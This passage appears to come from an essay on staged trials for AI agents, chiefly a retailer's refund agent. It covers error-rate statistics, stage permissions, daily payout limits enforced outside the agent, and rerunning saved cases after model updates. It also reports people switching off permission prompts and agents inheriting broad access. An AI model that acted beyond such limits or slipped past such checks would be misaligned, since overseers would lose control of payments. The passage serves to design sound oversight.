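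Some government actions encourage faster adoption. Nonalgorithmic reports that from 28 December 2026, certified health-record systems will no longer have to disclose how their predictive tools were built or how well they perform. Hospitals will then have to ask vendors for information they need to plan a trial. A draft US Senate bill would have Medicare test payments for AI that does clinical work independently.

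A binding federal check may already apply to Utah's pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the Food and Drug Administration's permission before the pilot began.

### A staged plan for the refund agent

The retailer has to write its own plan, and it can use the rule of three to set the length of each stage. Supporting a claim that the error rate is under 1% takes about 300 checked refunds without an error, or two days' work. For a rate under 0.1%, it takes about 3,000, or 15 days.

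| Stage | What the agent may do | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft refunds, with no access to the payment system | 300 checked refunds without an error |
| 2 | Pay refunds after a one-day hold, while a clerk checks every one | 3,000 checked refunds without an error |
| 3 | Pay refunds under $50 at once, up to $8,000 a day in total; a clerk approves larger ones | The permission expires after 90 days unless its named owner renews it |

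If refunds average $40, the daily limit is about one normal day's total, and an agent that malfunctioned all weekend could pay out at most $16,000. The payment system has to enforce the limit, because an instruction to the agent could drop out of its context window, as Summer Yue's did.

A refund counts as checked only if the clerk works it out before looking at the agent's answer. This takes 90 seconds per refund, as long as doing the job without an agent, so 15 days of checking delays about $1,850 in savings for the retailer. A quick glance takes less time but gives much weaker evidence. If the clerk notices only half of the errors, 3,000 refunds with no error found are evidence of an error rate under 0.2%, rather than under 0.1%. The retailer can measure the share of errors the clerk notices by adding deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and counting how many the clerk catches.

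Demanding a perfect run will also hold back some good agents. One that gets 0.05% of refunds wrong is twice as good as the plan requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without an error. The retailer can allow for a mistake or two if it accepts a longer trial:

| Errors allowed | Refunds needed to support a rate under 0.1% | Days | Chance that an agent with a 0.05% error rate passes |
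|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 15 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 24 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 32 | 39% |

The manager has to choose the row before the test starts. Starting with the first row and moving down after each error gives the agent several chances to pass, which lowers the confidence in the result below 95%.

The trial gives less assurance about rare cases because most of its 3,000 refunds are ordinary. If ten refunds a day involve a foreign currency, the trial includes only 150 of them, and 150 clean refunds support an error rate under 2%. Supporting a rate under 0.1% for foreign refunds would take 300 days. A problem that comes up once a month has only about a 39% chance of appearing in the trial. So the retailer might keep a clerk on foreign refunds indefinitely, which costs little at ten a day, and rely on the daily limit for problems nobody has thought of.

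Updates to the model weaken it in another way, because the record describes the old model's work. If the vendor changed models every 60 days and the retailer repeated the second stage each time, a clerk would be checking every refund for a quarter of the year. It would be less work to save the 3,000 refunds with their correct answers and rerun them on a test copy before accepting an update, much as Meta reruns its cases daily. A rerun would show if the agent could no longer handle gift cards, but it would miss a change at the card company because the saved refunds wouldn't include it.

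Spot checks in the third stage are slow to reveal a modest decline in accuracy. Suppose a clerk checks 20 refunds a day and an update raises the error rate to 1%. Each day's sample has an 18% chance of containing an error, so the first one would take more than five days to appear on average. A serious fault would show up sooner. The plan should also specify how to respond to errors. For example, any confirmed overpayment above $200 could return the agent to the second stage until somebody has found the cause.

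### When checks become formalities

Critics of such plans argue that people under pressure will avoid them or treat them as paperwork. There is good evidence that people avoid checks that interrupt them. The three developers switched off their prompts to work faster, and some users in Zhong and colleagues' collection abandoned their sandbox because of its repeated permission requests. Salomon and colleagues, who want more controls, warn that badly placed approvals become "click-through theater".

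Slow approval may also lead staff to use tools their employer hasn't approved. MIT's NANDA project reported in 2025 that only 40% of the companies it studied had bought a language model subscription, while workers at more than 90% of them regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. The sample was small, and companies may lack a subscription for reasons other than slow approval. But METR's trouble finding developers willing to work without AI also suggests that staff may turn to unapproved tools, since a ban is hard to enforce on people who would rather give up a task than do it unaided.

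Most of this evidence concerns chatbots and coding tools. A worker can leak customers' messages by pasting them into a personal chatbot, but can give the chatbot access to the payment system only if they have that access themselves. The three developers had such access, and their agents inherited it.

The choice of check therefore matters more than the number of checks. An approval form covers only the agents that staff declare, while a refund limit in the payment system or a read-only developer account on the production database also restricts undeclared ones. To give staff less reason to experiment in secret, the retailer could let them try any agent on a test copy of its orders the same afternoon they ask, and keep the 15-day trial for agents that will make payments to customers.
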